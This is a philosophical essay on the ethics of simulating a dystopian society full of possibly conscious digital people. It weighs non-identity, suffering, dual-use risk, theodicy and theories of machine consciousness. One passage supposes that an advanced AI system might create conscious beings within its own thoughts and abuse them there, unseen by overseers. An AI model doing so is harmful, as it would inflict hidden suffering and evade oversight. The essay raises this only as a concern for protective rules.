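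This example helps the critics less than it seems to, because the viewers would miss only an hour of football, while the people of a bad future would suffer as severely as anyone in the simulation. Mogensen notes that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue that the far future usually deserves priority, have suggested that a tiny chance of a large benefit might count as only a trivial benefit to each person who has that chance. This would matter only if the simulation changed the odds very slightly. On the earlier figures, it would spare each future person a 7 per cent chance of living in a bad society, which is not trivial.

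The critics have a better answer. Most cases that make thresholds attractive are emergencies, such as when a bomb is about to go off and torture is supposedly the only way to find it. The planners have centuries, and they can protect the future from the surveillance society by not adopting it. They would lose whatever good it might have brought, but losing a possible improvement is not a catastrophe. High stakes support the simulation more strongly if every option is untested, one of them may be disastrous, and the planners have no other way to find out which.

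Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that Greaves and MacAskill claim people must do what is best for the far future only in important decisions where, among other conditions, "there are no serious side-constraints". A plan to make a million people miserable seems to fall outside that claim. Bradley and Saad add that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the good of their own group, so the planners should be suspicious of any argument that leads them to do the same.

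### Whether anything can make up for extreme suffering

Some critics object in principle to making people suffer so that others can learn. People who hold suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The strictest believe that no amount of happiness for some people can make up for extreme suffering in others. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would torture one small child to make everyone happy in the end, and his brother says no. People planning to simulate a dystopia may face the same choice, but with many more people made to suffer.

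A classical utilitarian would answer yes, since she measures happiness and suffering on a single scale. Her best argument proceeds in small steps, which Mogensen sets out using the transmitter room. Suppose the staff could either rescue Jones or save a large number of other people from pain only slightly less intense than his. Saving the others seems better. Saving an even larger number from slightly milder pain seems better still. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than the annoyance of missing some football. If each step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends in a better outcome than it started with, then sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than rescuing Jones.

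Anyone who thinks extreme suffering can never be outweighed has to reject one of the steps. They have to say that, at some point, preventing a pain in any number of people is not worth a single case of a slightly worse pain. Suffering-focused philosophers can accept this, but it is awkward to draw such a sharp line between two pains that feel almost the same.

Mogensen accepts the argument about what is better but thinks people should still rescue Jones, because "better than" and "ought to do rather than" behave differently. He borrows an example about a train heading towards five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing her, rather than let it kill the five. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than push her in front of it, which would stop it but leave her with terrible injuries. It doesn't follow that you ought to divert the train towards her rather than push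 her. If you push her, she survives with a life barely worth living, so pushing is better for her than diverting the train and no worse for anyone else. A critic of the simulation can likewise accept that running it would make the future go better but deny that the planners may do so.

Someone who wants only to minimise extreme suffering could in principle support the simulation, because it might prevent more suffering than it causes. But if lost happiness does not count, the planners give up nothing that matters by abandoning the surveillance society, so they don't need an experiment to decide whether to abandon it. The experiment becomes worth considering again if every available way of life, including the present one, contains extreme suffering and nobody knows which contains the least. A society with almost no crime might then be worth investigating.

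### People who would not otherwise exist

Supporters can also deny that the experiment harms the simulated people, who would never have existed without it. If they are glad to be alive, it is not obvious what they have to complain about. This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An act can seem to wrong people even though they owe their existence to it and their lives are worth living.

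In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka gave an example that resembles the planners' proposal. A slaveholder offers to pay a couple to have a child who will become his slave. They accept, though they would not otherwise have had a child. The child's life is hard but worth living. The couple have not made the child worse off than it would have been, yet most people think they have done something terrible. One explanation is that they created someone to use that person badly.

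Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence, that Emma's company could give her enough pleasure to make her life good on balance. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that he could not justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he had once supported a large pay rise for her. They argue that even if treating someone well could make up for treating the same person badly, it could not make up for treating someone else badly. A thief does not make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. Similarly, if 70 per cent of the people in the surveillance society were happy, their happiness would not compensate the rest.

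The defence works only if the inhabitants' lives are worth living, so it is weakest when the planners choose a society because they expect many lives in it to be dreadful. The agency that simulates torture could hardly claim that its subjects benefit from existing. The planners of the surveillance society might honestly expect most lives in it to be good. But the experiment is justified by the possibility that the society turns out badly, and if it does, the defence fails for the inhabitants whose lives are not worth living.

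The inhabitants' own approval may not do much to justify the simulation either. They might say they were glad to exist only because they had erased every memory of wishing otherwise. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) advise against making minds that will probably suffer a great deal, even if those minds would be glad to exist, and are particularly worried that designers could engineer this gladness.

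The defence also stops applying once the simulated people exist. Suppose misery starts to rise in the thirtieth year, and the planners could end the surveillance or restore everyone's memories. If they do neither for another twenty years, they make living people worse off than they would otherwise have been. The planners might want to wait to see whether the society recovers by itself, but they could no longer claim that the inhabitants would otherwise not have existed.

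The non-identity problem also complicates the planners' motive. The civilisation's choice of a way of life will affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who live in a bad future will owe their existence to the choice of that future. Mogensen argues that such considerations give some grounds to doubt that people have a duty to improve the far future, even if doing so would be best. Supporters can't easily use non-identity to excuse what they do to the simulated people and then ignore it when they discuss the future people they want to protect, because the excuse applies to both groups if lives in the bad society are worth living and to neither if they are not.

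### How many people a reliable answer takes

Even someone who accepts a single run may object to the number the planners would need. If runs are independent and each has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the surveillance society fails one time in ten and the planners want at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. They would need 29 runs, because the chance that none fails is 5.2 per cent after 28 runs and 4.7 per cent after 29.

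The same calculation shows how many clean runs the planners would need before they could call the society safe. If they want to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of runs fail, they need 299 without a single failure. Assuming a million people and fifty years in each run, the totals are:

| Failure rate to detect or rule out | Runs needed | People created | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
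| 10% | 29 | 29 million | 1.45 billion |
| 5% | 59 | 59 million | 2.95 billion |
| 1% | 299 | 299 million | 14.95 billion |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 billion | 149.75 billion |

A civilisation about to adopt a way of life permanently might not accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster. But to rule out a risk of 0.1 per cent, it would have to create about three billion people. If their society were worse than the planners hoped, the simulation could be what Saad calls a catastrophic simulation, one that contains catastrophic quantities of suffering or other bad things.

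Most of these people might not be victims. If one run in ten fails, 29 runs would produce about three failed societies on average, with about three million people in them. The planners could reduce that number by stopping at the first failure. They would then need about 9.5 runs on average, and at most one society would fail. If the society is sound, most of the lives in a long series of runs without failures might be good.

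But stopping early leaves the planners knowing only that the society can fail. They might have been unlucky. A society that fails once in a thousand runs is ten times safer than the 1 per cent standard, yet there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 299 runs would fail. Another few hundred runs would create another few hundred million people. The planners would face the same choice whenever someone proposed a new version of the society.

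The planners could also start several runs from the same saved point. If 29 runs shared their first twenty years and then split, they would contain 890 million person-years instead of 1.45 billion. But any accident from those twenty years would affect all 29. Repeating a run exactly would teach nothing new and might do harm. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, so in their view, running a backup by mistake would double the suffering.

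Smaller populations would help more. If each run had a thousand people, the planners could do all 299 runs with fewer than 300,000. But they would need some reason to think that a village under surveillance behaves like a city, and the worst effects might appear only when strangers can watch each other.

### What a tyrant could learn

The simulations could also endanger people outside them, since someone could use the planners' findings to keep a dystopia going. In the surveillance simulation, for example, the planners might discover which memories people have to lose before they stop complaining.

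This is an example of dual use, in which the same research can help or harm people depending on who has it. Saad thinks people are likely to underestimate the danger from simulations. Each group that uses them may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the overall risk grows as more groups use them. If a thousand groups could read the planners' record and each had a one in a thousand chance of misusing it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would.

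Saad expects that some researchers will find it hard to give up work that advances their careers when the risk from any one run is tiny. Norms of open science encourage them to share their methods, and people do not usually hold them responsible for what others later do with their findings. Someone could also release the record of a simulated tyranny by accident. Saad notes that accidents with lethal pathogens are not uncommon, even in laboratories with strict safety rules.

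Supporters can reply that tyrants already have history books, and that the people who oppose them also need to know how tyrannies work. If a simulation shows that a secret police force depends on neighbours informing on each other, both citizens and rulers could learn from this. That seems right for some findings. But history gives rulers only a limited number of examples, and they can't repeat them with changes. A government with its own simulation could test a thousand ways of suppressing a revolt and use the most effective one.

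The planners could publish only their verdict that the surveillance society goes badly. This would be of little use to a tyrant, but without an explanation it would also be much less useful to everyone else. They might keep the explanation secret, but they would have to trust everyone with access to it for as long as the record existed. A long reflection could last for centuries, and the archive might outlive the institutions guarding it.

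Saad suggests regulating research simulations early, because powerful people will resist new rules once they depend on the technology. His concern here is misuse against the outside world, but rules could also protect the people inside the simulations.

### Protecting people inside a computer

Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively propose such protections. They point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone noticing, so digital minds may need something like child protection services. An advanced AI system might also create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them there, so rules against mind crime may have to restrict what AI systems do in their private thoughts.

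To enforce this, a government would need to be able to monitor any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors that could search a machine, report any crime and then discard their memories of everything else. This would protect people's privacy better than an ordinary search. A civilisation trying to prevent simulations like the planners' might therefore need constant surveillance and deliberate forgetting, though on a much smaller scale.

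Bostrom and Shulman allow that limited harms to simulated characters created for entertainment might be justified if it would be permissible to treat humans or animals similarly in similar circumstances. The planners could apply this test to research. An ethics committee might let adults volunteer for an unpleasant experiment that they could leave at any time, but it would not let researchers raise children in a society they suspected would make the children miserable, with no way out and no idea that they were in an experiment. The test would rule out the surveillance simulation in its present form.

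Bostrom and Shulman think there may be even less room for exceptions with digital minds than with humans, since it may be easier to create digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering. The planners would then have to show that they could not learn the same things from minds that don't suffer.

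## Whether learning to avoid an evil requires that someone suffer it

A supporter of such simulations might argue that someone has to suffer, because nobody can find out that a way of life makes people miserable until it has done so. Philosophers of religion have debated a similar claim for decades. Some have proposed that a good and all-powerful God would allow disease and earthquakes because people need such things in order to learn.

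In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), the philosopher Richard Swinburne calls these things natural evils, meaning bad states that people neither cause on purpose nor allow through negligence. He thinks God has several reasons to permit them. The one that concerns learning has four steps:

1. It is a great good that people can choose freely between helping and harming each other.
2. To make such a choice, they need well-founded beliefs about what their actions will cause.
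3. The best reason to believe that one thing causes another is that the second has followed the first many times, in varied conditions.
4. So people can be sure how to cause or prevent suffering only if suffering has already happened, and has followed regularly from its causes.

Swinburne gives the example of asbestosis. People can now choose whether to protect future generations from this disease because they know its cause from records of people who came into contact with blue asbestos and died thirty years later. Most people have only heard about the danger from others, but Swinburne points out that a chain of informants has to begin with someone who found out in another way.

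### Why God does not simply tell people

Stump's *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil* (1983) replies to an earlier version of this argument in Swinburne's book *The Existence of God*. She makes two main objections, according to Oxford University Press' study guide to the paper, *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil Essay Questions*. The first is that people need not learn the consequences of their actions from experience, because God could give them the knowledge himself, for instance by warning everyone about asbestos in a dream. The second is that the value of the knowledge does not justify the evils.

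Swinburne later weakened his claim in response to Stump and other critics. He had argued that people need natural evils to know the consequences of their actions at all. By 1998 he accepted that God could plant true beliefs in people's minds, so that someone with no experience of hydrogen might find herself convinced that it explodes when lit. He thinks this might just about count as knowledge. He now says that without natural evils people could not have very well-justified knowledge, or the chance to find things out for themselves. He thinks justification matters because people can use doubt as an excuse. For example, as long as it is uncertain whether smoking causes cancer, smoking is less obviously bad.

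God could remove the doubt by answering questions. Swinburne imagines someone asking how to kill John and being told that John will die if she shoots him. He thinks anyone who could get such answers would conclude that a perfectly good being controlled the world and saw everything she did. She would be like a child in a nursery whose mother is looking in at the door. If the child wants her mother's approval more than she wants to hit her brother, she will feel no real temptation and so will have no real choice. Someone who also expected God to decide her fate after death would be tempted even less. On this view, God has to keep his distance and let people learn from what happens.

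As a possible compromise, people could receive hunches from no obvious source and find that these always come true. Swinburne replies that even if one kind of hunch has always been right, some doubt remains about a new kind. Planners who had tested their simulation only on familiar societies would likewise have some doubt about its results for unfamiliar ones.

### What changes when the planners take God's place

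Swinburne and Stump were arguing about God, and the comparison with the planners is ours, not theirs.

Stump's first objection has little force against the planners. God could tell people that asbestos kills because he already knows it, whereas the planners do not know whether the surveillance society would make people miserable. Her second objection is also weaker against the planners than against God. One reason to agree with it is that a warning about asbestos is useful only in a world where asbestos kills, and God did not have to make such a world. The planners are not to blame for how hard it is to predict how a society will turn out.

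But Swinburne's argument proves less than they need. It requires only that people have already suffered in ways similar enough to support a prediction, not that anyone suffer the very thing the planners want to avoid. An architect puts a railing on a new balcony although nobody has fallen from it, because people have fallen from other balconies. Swinburne allows for this sort of evidence when he says that a scientific theory might predict that heroin kills from the effects of chemically similar drugs, though less reliably than observed deaths from heroin would. He doubts that anyone could predict that a drug causes pain if no drug had ever caused an unpleasant sensation.

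People already know from experience how shame and loneliness affect them, and many have lived under governments that spied on them. To justify the simulation on Swinburne's grounds, the planners would have to show that this experience is too different from life in the surveillance society to be a good guide. This claim is fairly plausible for memory editing, but much less so for surveillance.

The planners would also have to show that they need to be so sure. Swinburne wants people to have well-justified beliefs so that they face serious choices. The planners only want to avoid a bad society, and if they have a decent alternative, a strong suspicion is enough reason to choose it. They would need more certainty if they expected their descendants to use doubt as an excuse to ignore the warning, as smokers once did with doubts about whether smoking causes cancer.

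Once the planners had their answer, they could tell everyone. People who read the results would not feel that a perfectly good being was watching them, and would still be free to adopt the surveillance society. Swinburne's reason for letting people learn from what happens, rather than from an authority, therefore does not apply. He also values the search for knowledge in itself, but the planners would be searching whichever method they used.

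The planners could also watch simulated people whom they knew to be unconscious, if they had some assurance that these people behaved as conscious ones would. Swinburne denies God this kind of option when he asks why fawns have to suffer in forest fires that no one sees. If God merely made people believe that the fawns suffered, so that they would take care to protect others, Swinburne argues, he would be deceiving them on an enormous scale. This objection doesn't apply to the planners, because they would know that the simulated people weren't suffering.

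### The right to let some suffer for others

Even if suffering is the only way to learn something, it does not follow that anyone may inflict it. Swinburne recognises this and argues separately that God has the right to let some people suffer for the benefit of others.

Swinburne begins with parents, who he thinks are entitled to impose some burdens on their children because they give them life, food and an education. They may make an older child help a younger one or, for the sake of relations in the neighbourhood, send a child to a local school where she will be a little unhappy. A stranger has no such rights. Swinburne concludes that God, who gives people far more than their parents do, has greater rights over them.

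Swinburne thinks these rights have limits. God must give each person a life that is good on balance, and the suffering must not be too intense or last too long. If someone's life on earth is bad on balance, God has to make up for it after death. Swinburne interprets Kant's rule against using people as allowing God to use a woman's suffering to help others, as long as God does her more good than harm overall and she was in no position to choose for herself.

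The planners could make a surprisingly strong case that they have this right. They would create the simulated people and keep their world running, which no parent does. In *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, Speaks (2006) considers the complaint that a God who makes one person suffer for another's freedom is like an evil doctor. He lists two differences, that God has authority over people and that God could not have asked them first. The planners could not have asked the simulated people first either. They could even provide an afterlife by moving everyone to a pleasant simulation after the fifty years.

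Swinburne would probably not accept the claim. He mentions that people sent animals into space to see what would happen to them before sending humans, and says that humans had no right to do many such experiments, although they produced useful knowledge. He thinks only God has the right to make animals suffer so that they can show courage. The planners would also find it harder to give the people who had the worst lives their promised compensation, because a later government might switch off the pleasant simulation to save money.

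The right also shrinks as people grow up. Swinburne thinks competent adults have some right to reject the life God has arranged for them, and he points out that they can end it, though he believes doing so is wrong. By this standard, the planners would owe every adult in the simulation a way out other than death. That would distort the experiment, because if the most miserable people left, the society would look happier than it was.

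Some critics deny that even God has the right Swinburne describes. The philosopher David McNaughton, in *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, argues that parents have duties beyond making a child's life good on balance. A father who never educated his daughter could not excuse himself by pointing out that she had benefited from him overall. Rich parents also do not have greater rights over their children just because they can give them more.

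McNaughton mainly objects that Swinburne treats a lack of authority as the only thing that makes it wrong to harm one person for the good of others. McNaughton thinks some ways of treating a person are wrong whatever authority one has over them. He allows that it might be right to torture an innocent person to prevent a nuclear war, but not to make a good situation better. If the planners' civilisation is already living well and could carry on as it is, the simulation looks more like the second case.

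Swinburne and McNaughton also disagree about whether God may force people to make sacrifices for others. Both accept that a human carer may not force such sacrifices on the person in her care. Swinburne exempts God because, before God creates someone, there is no fact about how well her life would otherwise have gone, so God cannot make it worse. McNaughton replies that God could have put her in a different world, and that her life should be compared with the one she would have had there.

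The planners could find out how people's lives would have gone in another universe, which is normally hard to know. Their comparison run, without surveillance or memory editing, would show how a million people with the same minds fared when the planners left them alone. If those people were happy, the planners would find it difficult to tell the people in the dystopia that no better life had been available to them.

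Finally, a supporter could say that the simulated people benefit from being useful. Swinburne thinks it is a great good for someone to be of use, even if she does not know it, and he counts a fawn that dies in a fire as privileged because other deer learn from its death. He asks the reader to imagine having only a few minutes to live, and choosing whether to spend them enjoying a drug, with no effect on anyone else, or in the pain of giving birth to a child who would not otherwise exist. He thinks the life spent giving birth is obviously better.

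Many people would agree, but the woman in this example chooses a few minutes of pain for herself, while the planners would be choosing up to fifty years of it for someone else. If being useful could turn those years into a good life, the planners could do almost anything to people and still call themselves their benefactors, as long as they recorded the results. The requirement to be a benefactor on balance would then protect hardly anyone. Swinburne himself quotes a later paper in which Stump says that suffering seems clearly unjust if it is compensated only by benefits to someone other than the sufferer.

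### Knowing that people suffer and knowing what it is like

Someone who has never had a migraine can know that migraines are painful, how long they last and how many people get them, but not what one feels like. Swinburne thinks the best way to know how it feels to be burnt is to have been burnt. Watching other people get burnt also teaches a person quite a lot, but reports are less reliable, because people may lie, exaggerate or lack the words.

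To choose between societies, the planners mostly need to know how many people would suffer, how badly and for how long. A health minister can decide to pay for migraine treatment without having had a migraine, because patients and doctors can tell her what she needs to know.

The severity of people's suffering is harder to report than the number who suffer. Suppose one society leaves a tenth of its people in constant dread of being watched, and another leaves a tenth grieving for something they cannot remember. The numbers are the same, so planners have to judge which feeling is worse. A person who had lived with both could probably tell them, and they could act on her answer without feeling either. So someone may need to have had the experience, but it does not have to be the planners.

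Such a witness would be hard to find where people can edit their memories, because someone who had been through both might have erased the memory of one. The planners might have to ask people to compare each feeling with more familiar ones while they still had it.

People also sometimes ignore what they know until they have experienced it. Many people smoke even though they know the risks. A civilisation that has been comfortable for centuries might not be much troubled to read that 30 per cent of people in a society were severely depressed. But a vivid experience can also mislead people. A planner who spent one terrible day in the surveillance society might reject it even if such days were extremely rare.

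The simulation would give the planners a record of what the simulated people did and said and how their minds worked, but not the experience itself. A nurse who has never been burned can learn a great deal about the pain of burns from what her patients do and say, and the planners would learn in the same way. A planner who wanted to know how it felt to lose a memory under surveillance would have to try it herself. The planners would need the simulated people to be conscious only if the record would be different without consciousness.

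## Whether an accurate simulation must contain people who suffer

Suppose the planners give each simulated person a misery score that rises by one point whenever a neighbour remembers something that person has erased. After fifty years the scores will be high, but the planners will have learned nothing, because they wrote the rule themselves. To learn something new, they need a model that computes how a mind reacts to surveillance and missing memories. If that computation is much like what happens in a human mind, the simulated dread may be real.

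To show whether people would suffer in a society, a simulation may need so much detail that the people in it actually suffer. The novelist Banks assumes this in his Simming Problem, but fiction doesn't have to prove its assumptions. The planners could escape the dilemma if no computation is conscious, however closely it imitates a brain. They could also escape it by predicting how the society would fare without modelling anyone in it, or by finding a way to check whether a program contains someone who could suffer.

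### Whether a program can feel anything

People who expect conscious computers usually accept computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives reasons to doubt this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He favours biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

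Engineers designed computers so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth thinks evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware in this way. For example, neurons signal each other with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. An engineer replacing one of these neurons would have to invent a metabolism for silicon.

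In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth also argues that experience flows continuously and that a bare sequence of steps leaves this out. An algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two of its steps, so the planners could pause the surveillance society for a century in the middle of someone's panic attack without changing the result of the computation. A functionalist would reply that the person having the panic attack would not notice the pause.

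Seth's account of emotion is most directly relevant to suffering. He thinks a brain's primary function is to keep its body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood oxygen. He thinks this helps explain why moods and emotions feel good or bad. A simulated person has only a simulated heart, which can stop without anything in the computer dying.

Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that most researchers do not share his view. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine that is not alive.

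Seth also argues that a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that this depends on what consciousness is. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm contains no water, and the comparison with rain can't show whether feeling is more like rain or addition. Seth agrees that a simulation can bring a thing into existence if the thing is itself a computation, so the two sides disagree more about consciousness than about simulation. Kanai and Ma claim that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should say what the simulation lacks, but they don't claim that every simulated brain is conscious.

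Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not just on what the system computes. Kanai and Ma describe a 2024 paper in which Findlay and colleagues apply the theory to an ordinary computer that simulates another system of logic gates. According to the theory, the computer can reproduce everything the simulated system does without having the same experience, because its own circuits are connected differently.

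If the capacity to suffer depends on hardware as well as software, planners could simulate a surveillance society accurately on ordinary computers without harming anyone. But running the same program on chips built more like brains might create a million victims. An engineer could do this unintentionally while looking for faster hardware.

### The dancing qualia argument

Functionalists often defend their view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts until no neurons are left. Each part responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person behaves as before throughout. If replacing one neuron made no difference to her consciousness, it is hard to see why replacing the next one would, and strange to think that her experience faded while she went on describing it.

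Chalmers has a related argument about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Bradley and Saad use a version of it to work out what a digital mind would feel:

1. Take a healthy adult who is looking at a red apple, and a digital system that works in the same way as her brain. Imagine a series of intermediate systems between them, each of which also works in the same way and differs from the next in no more than a tenth of its parts.
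2. Suppose that the digital system's experience is very different from hers, and that the apple looks green to it.
3. Somewhere in the series, then, there are two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ noticeably.
4. Switch a single person back and forth between those two systems. The apple will look red, then green, then red again.
5. Both systems work in the same way, so she will go on saying that the apple looks just as it did.
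6. It is implausible that a rational person with a healthy mind could miss such a change. So the digital system's experience is probably not very different from hers after all.

About ten stages are enough to get from the human to the digital system, and a change in experience from red to green over ten stages must include at least one shift that is easy to see. This answers the objection to the third step that experience could shift slightly at every stage.

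Bradley and Saad conclude only that if the digital system is conscious, its experiences are similar to the human's. So if the people in the surveillance society are conscious, those who weep and lie awake for the reasons humans do are miserable. The argument is weaker against the view that they feel nothing. On that view, the switch would turn the person's consciousness off and on, and people sometimes fail to notice gaps in their own consciousness, just as someone who nods off for a second in a lecture may sincerely deny it.

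According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block thinks the replacement story assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on biology, the person's experience would change as her neurons were replaced, but she might not notice, because experience can change without the person being aware of the change. Psychologists have found that people can miss surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at.

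Seth objects to the first step. If no silicon part can do exactly what a neuron does, the series of intermediate systems is impossible. Bradley and Saad need the laws of nature to allow the series, even if nobody ever builds it. They require the silicon to copy only enough detail to determine how the person would behave, not every atom. That requirement is easier to meet, but if stray nitric oxide affects behaviour, the silicon has to reproduce those effects too.

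### The view the planners would have to bet on

If Seth is right that silicon can't do what neurons do, the simulation may be harmless. But the simulated people may also behave differently from real ones, which would give the planners less reason to trust the result.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, describe two views a biological naturalist could hold. The first is that living brains process information in ways no computer can. Scientists could test this, but if it is true, a computer can't fully reproduce human behaviour. The second is that a computer might process information just as a brain does and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material. Only the second view would allow the planners to run an accurate simulation without victims.

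*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Block's "meat hypothesis", the suggestion that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out a computation as well as on the computation itself. Klatzmann and Doerig compare a logic gate made of wires with one made of pipes, which does the same logic using water instead of electricity.

Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could ever support this view. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does the same processing. She reports the same experiences as before and gets the same results in every test. Someone could still insist that she is no longer conscious, but they would have to dismiss everything she says and does, and scientists have no other evidence about consciousness. Researchers have already implanted electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex,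 and they know from her reports that the electrodes made her see simple shapes of light.

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a view no one can test may still be true. But the planners would be risking a million lives on it, and nothing in the simulation would show them if they were wrong.

A rougher simulation might still forecast misery accurately, but the planners would have no evidence that its roughness kept the simulated people from feeling that misery. Weather is chaotic, so a computer that rounds its numbers soon gets any particular day wrong, yet it can still get the climate right. Similarly, simulated people might act differently from real ones on a given day while the overall amount of misery comes out right. The omitted details would, by assumption, make no difference to the forecast, so an accurate forecast would not show that suffering depends on them.

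### What experts think

Lucius Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with expertise in fields such as digital minds, AI policy, forecasting and philosophy. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), their median estimates were:

| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
| --- | --- |
| They are possible in principle | 90% |
| They will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| They will exist by 2050 | 50% |
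| They will exist by 2100 | 65% |

These figures do not settle whether the people in the simulated surveillance society would be conscious. The survey's report, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), covers brain-like and quantum hardware as well as machine-learning systems, so an expert could think digital minds possible and still doubt that an ordinary computer could run one. People who study digital minds may also be more inclined than others to think them possible. The report cites a 2020 survey in which 36.21 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, which was the most popular view but well short of a majority.

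Researchers can also check an AI system for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, but the results depend heavily on which theories they use. Seth notes that an influential 2023 review by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues considered only theories and models that assume computational functionalism, and that they said their conclusions depended on this assumption. A planner who doubts functionalism would therefore learn little from finding many of these features in a system.

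Klatzmann and Doerig report that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less about why. If current systems lack consciousness because they have no bodies, for instance, the planners can't assume that simulated people would lack it too, since they would give each one a virtual body and a life.

### Predicting people without creating them

Even if programs can be conscious, the planners might not need conscious ones. They want to know how a population would fare, and an efficient model might use probabilities to predict this without representing any particular person.

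Suppose the planners describe people by ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether they have erased a memory this year and whether they trust their neighbours. That makes 1,024 kinds of people. The planners could track how many inhabitants belong to each kind and how quickly people move between kinds. It is hard to believe that a list of about a thousand slowly changing numbers could suffer.

It is hard to find out how quickly people move. For familiar situations the planners could use surveys, but nobody has surveyed people who can edit their memories, so they might have to get the figures from detailed models of individual minds. That could still be a great improvement, because a thousand detailed minds running for a month each would live through about 83 years in total, compared with fifty million years in a full run. But in a month the planners would not see anything that takes decades to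 build up, such as the loneliness of someone who has erased most of her marriage.

Some ways of calculating probabilities also involve simulating people in detail. The Monte Carlo method, a common way to deal with uncertainty, runs many possible versions of a system and counts the results. If planners read that 30 per cent of people stop leaving the house, the computer may have produced that figure by running a thousand detailed versions of a person and counting the 300 who stayed indoors.

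Leaving out detail may not keep a simulation from containing a person. A model could approximate some parts of a mind and still compute the rest in enough detail to create a conscious person. That person need not resemble anyone real. A model of what a thousand different people have in common might itself be a new person. Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that a model full of abstractions could not be conscious, and replies that this would be very convenient if true. A part labelled "abstract" still performs computation, and a system of such parts may be sentient.

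The planners could also try to produce a person's behaviour by a different process. The extreme case is a lookup table, a list of what someone would do after every possible series of events. Kanai and Ma once proposed that two states of a system are the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs, which would make such a table equivalent to the person. They now think this definition misses something important because it ignores how the system produces its outputs, so they would also compare what happens when someone interferes with its internal parts. A table that behaves like a miserable person might fail that comparison, and so might not be miserable.

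No one could use such a table for the surveillance society. If just ten different things could happen to a person each day, a table covering fifty years would need more than 10^18,000 entries. Someone would also have to work out each entry, perhaps by simulating the person living through that history. A practical program would have to calculate its answers instead of storing them. The more space it saves by calculating them the way a mind does, the harder it is to be sure that the program isn't a mind.

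### Whether societies have shortcuts

The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which is 500,500, so nobody has to add them one at a time. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the only way to find its state after a thousand steps is to go through all thousand. If societies are like this, the planners will have to simulate all fifty years.

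Complicated things can have simple regularities, so a society's complexity doesn't prove that it is irreducible. Nobody has proved that societies lack such regularities. Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. But his result doesn't show that any particular program is hard to predict, and many are easy.

The planners also don't need to predict everything. Anyone with a gauge can measure the pressure in a balloon and work out how it will change when the balloon warms up, without following every molecule. Seth describes measures that researchers have developed to detect whether a large-scale quantity is informationally closed, meaning that knowing the small-scale details would not help anyone to predict it better. The planners could ask whether misery is closed in this sense. If last year's misery figures predict next year's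 as well as a full record of everybody's thoughts would, the planners can leave the thoughts out.

They could check this for existing societies with data from real people, but the answer might differ under surveillance. Seth introduces these measures because he suspects that brains lack this kind of closure, and societies may often lack it too. One person who refuses to inform on her neighbour can start a revolt, and no one can tell from the average level of discontent who she is or when she will refuse.

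A proof that societies are computationally irreducible would not show that an accurate simulation of one contains people who suffer. Irreducibility would mean that the computer has to go through every step, but those steps might not produce anyone's thoughts. Wolfram's own examples include grids of black and white squares that follow a simple rule, and people don't generally think these grids feel anything.

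### Testing a program for people

If the planners can't rule out conscious programs in general, they might be able to check particular ones. Yudkowsky proposes a nonperson test, which returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of programs that aren't people, but it must never clear one that is. This is because wrongly clearing a program could create a victim, whereas a needless "don't know" only deprives the planners of a useful model.

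The planners could use several tests for showing that a program is not a person, and run any program that passes at least one. Yudkowsky hopes that quick tests would clear most of the models a machine needs, so that more specific tests are needed only for models of people. But each added test is another chance to wrongly clear a program that is a person. If each of ten tests wrongly cleared 1 per cent of such programs, and their mistakes were unrelated, the ten together would clear nearly 10 per cent.

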